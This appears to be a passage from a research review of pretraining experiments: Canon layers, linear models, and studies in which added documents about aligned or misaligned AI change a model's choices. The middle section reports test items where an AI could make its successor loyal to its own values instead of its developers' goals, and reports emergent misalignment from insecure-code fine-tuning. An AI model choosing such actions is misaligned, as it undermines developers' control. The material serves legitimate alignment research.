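Part 4.2 reports 64 larger runs, with up to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Each 8-billion-parameter run cost roughly $100,000. At every size, the worst transformer with Canon layers now had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best one without them, although the gain was only 0.8 to 1.5 points at the best settings. With Canon layers, the 8-billion-parameter model needed about 30 percent fewer tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

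The toy results for *linear models*, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory, also held on ordinary text. With Canon layers, the simplest linear model matched or beat two more complicated ones on both generated data and web text. As on the toy tasks, the linear models were worse than transformers at retrieving information from their input. The gap appeared with as little as 500 tokens of text, even when the linear models' benchmark averages were as good as the transformers' or better.

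The larger runs couldn't test the prediction about longer chains, because almost none of the models could follow even two links. Each prompt in this test contains the birth years of three people and says that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. When asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, most models did little better than the 33 percent expected from guessing. The largest transformers reached about 50 percent, but most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. The cause of the gains in the other tests is also uncertain, because the transformers with Canon layers also had a reduced form of position encoding.

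Allen-Zhu concludes that toy tasks can be better than ordinary pretraining at distinguishing between designs. They were in this case, but only the large runs could show that, because a design that helps only on toy tasks would also produce a clear toy gain and no visible effect on a moderate amount of web text.

### Documents about AI systems

Toy corpora leave out what ordinary text is about, which doesn't change how a network design works but may affect a model's behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text, and varied the discussion of AI in it. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI systems, removing about 9 percent of the pretraining data in the process. For two others, they added generated documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which AI systems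 face high-stakes choices, amounting to about 1 percent of the data. The AI systems act well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

Each test question describes a situation to an AI assistant and offers two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the goals its developers specified or to the assistant's own values. The added documents covered situations similar to those in about two thirds of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

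| Pretraining text | Situations in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50 percent, so the ordinary model may have had little consistent preference. The documents about aligned AI gave the model a strong preference, which carried over to situations they didn't cover. The documents about misaligned AI had a small effect on the model's choices in the situations they covered and none in other situations.

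All the models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The gap was 25 points, down from 36 before post-training. The model trained with documents about misaligned AI also chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model. This resembles the earlier finding that including some 4chan posts in the pretraining data makes toxicity easier to suppress later.

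The documents also worked when they were added only at the end of pretraining. Without the prompt, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 13.2 percent of the time when the documents were included throughout training, and 15.2 percent when they were included only in the last 1 percent. Adding them lowered the average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points. But each condition had only one pretraining run, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in a real situation.

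Researchers could have predicted some of this from a toy corpus. Joshi and colleagues' model applied an agent's habits to an operator the agent had never used, much as this model applied the behavior in the documents to new situations. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a model can use what it learns from a statement to answer questions in a different form. Toy fine-tuning experiments also suggest that later training often leaves earlier tendencies partly in place.

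Tice and colleagues found that examples of aligned AI had much more effect than examples of misaligned AI. A toy corpus in which "aligned" and "misaligned" are interchangeable labels could not have predicted this difference. It also could not have shown that a model would apply descriptions of AI systems to itself, because that requires some understanding of what an AI system is. Tice and colleagues also found that documents about aligned AI didn't protect a model from emergent misalignment.

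### What is true and what sounds true

A model's behavior can also depend on how far pretraining has progressed. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of two open model families, Olmo 3 and Apertus, that the developers had saved throughout pretraining.

One test starts with examples of obvious claims labeled true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then has to label claims that are surprising but true, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, and claims that are false but widely believed. The first set fits two rules, labeling by what is true or by what sounds true. Labels on the second set show which rule the model is following. The models kept switching between the two rules during pretraining, and further training didn't steadily move them toward the truth.

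In a similar test, the examples are sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, and the model has to work out the next sum instead of continuing the pattern with 4. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 82 percent after 2.21 trillion.

Scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable over the same period, so the swings weren't just general noise. The answers' probabilities also swung, so strict right-or-wrong scoring didn't create the effect. One more training step hardly changed a model's behavior, and averaging the weights of five saved copies reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

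Wen and colleagues suggest that general methods compete with shallow ones for the network's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training may determine which the network uses. But the training text was in random order, so two neighboring stretches of 20 billion tokens should be very similar. It isn't obvious how training on them could take a model from 81 percent to zero and back.

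The toy experiments on truth gave little reason to expect this. Ravfogel and colleagues' model began to separate true texts from false ones in a single transition, but its corpus had no false statements that sounded true. On the web, what sounds true usually is true, so a model probably gets almost the same loss on most text whether it goes by what is true or by what sounds true. Training may therefore do little to keep the model following one rule rather than the other.

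A model that switches to what sounds true may still retain the facts. Joshi and colleagues' toy model seemed to compute both the true and the false answer and then select one. Probing the saved copies of Olmo 3 could show whether it does the same.

The switches can affect later training. Wen and colleagues gave the same additional mathematics training to two copies of Olmo 3, one saved after 4.5 trillion tokens of pretraining and the other after 4.9 trillion. The earlier copy then answered 36.3 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, and the later copy answered 29.8 percent. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some copies more misaligned and others slightly less misaligned. An experiment that fine-tunes only one copy could therefore have come out differently if pretraining had stopped a little earlier.

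Researchers could study the switching with fewer resources by generating a corpus in which they set how often a plausible statement is false. They could save the model every few hundred training steps to see whether it switches more when the two rules nearly always agree.
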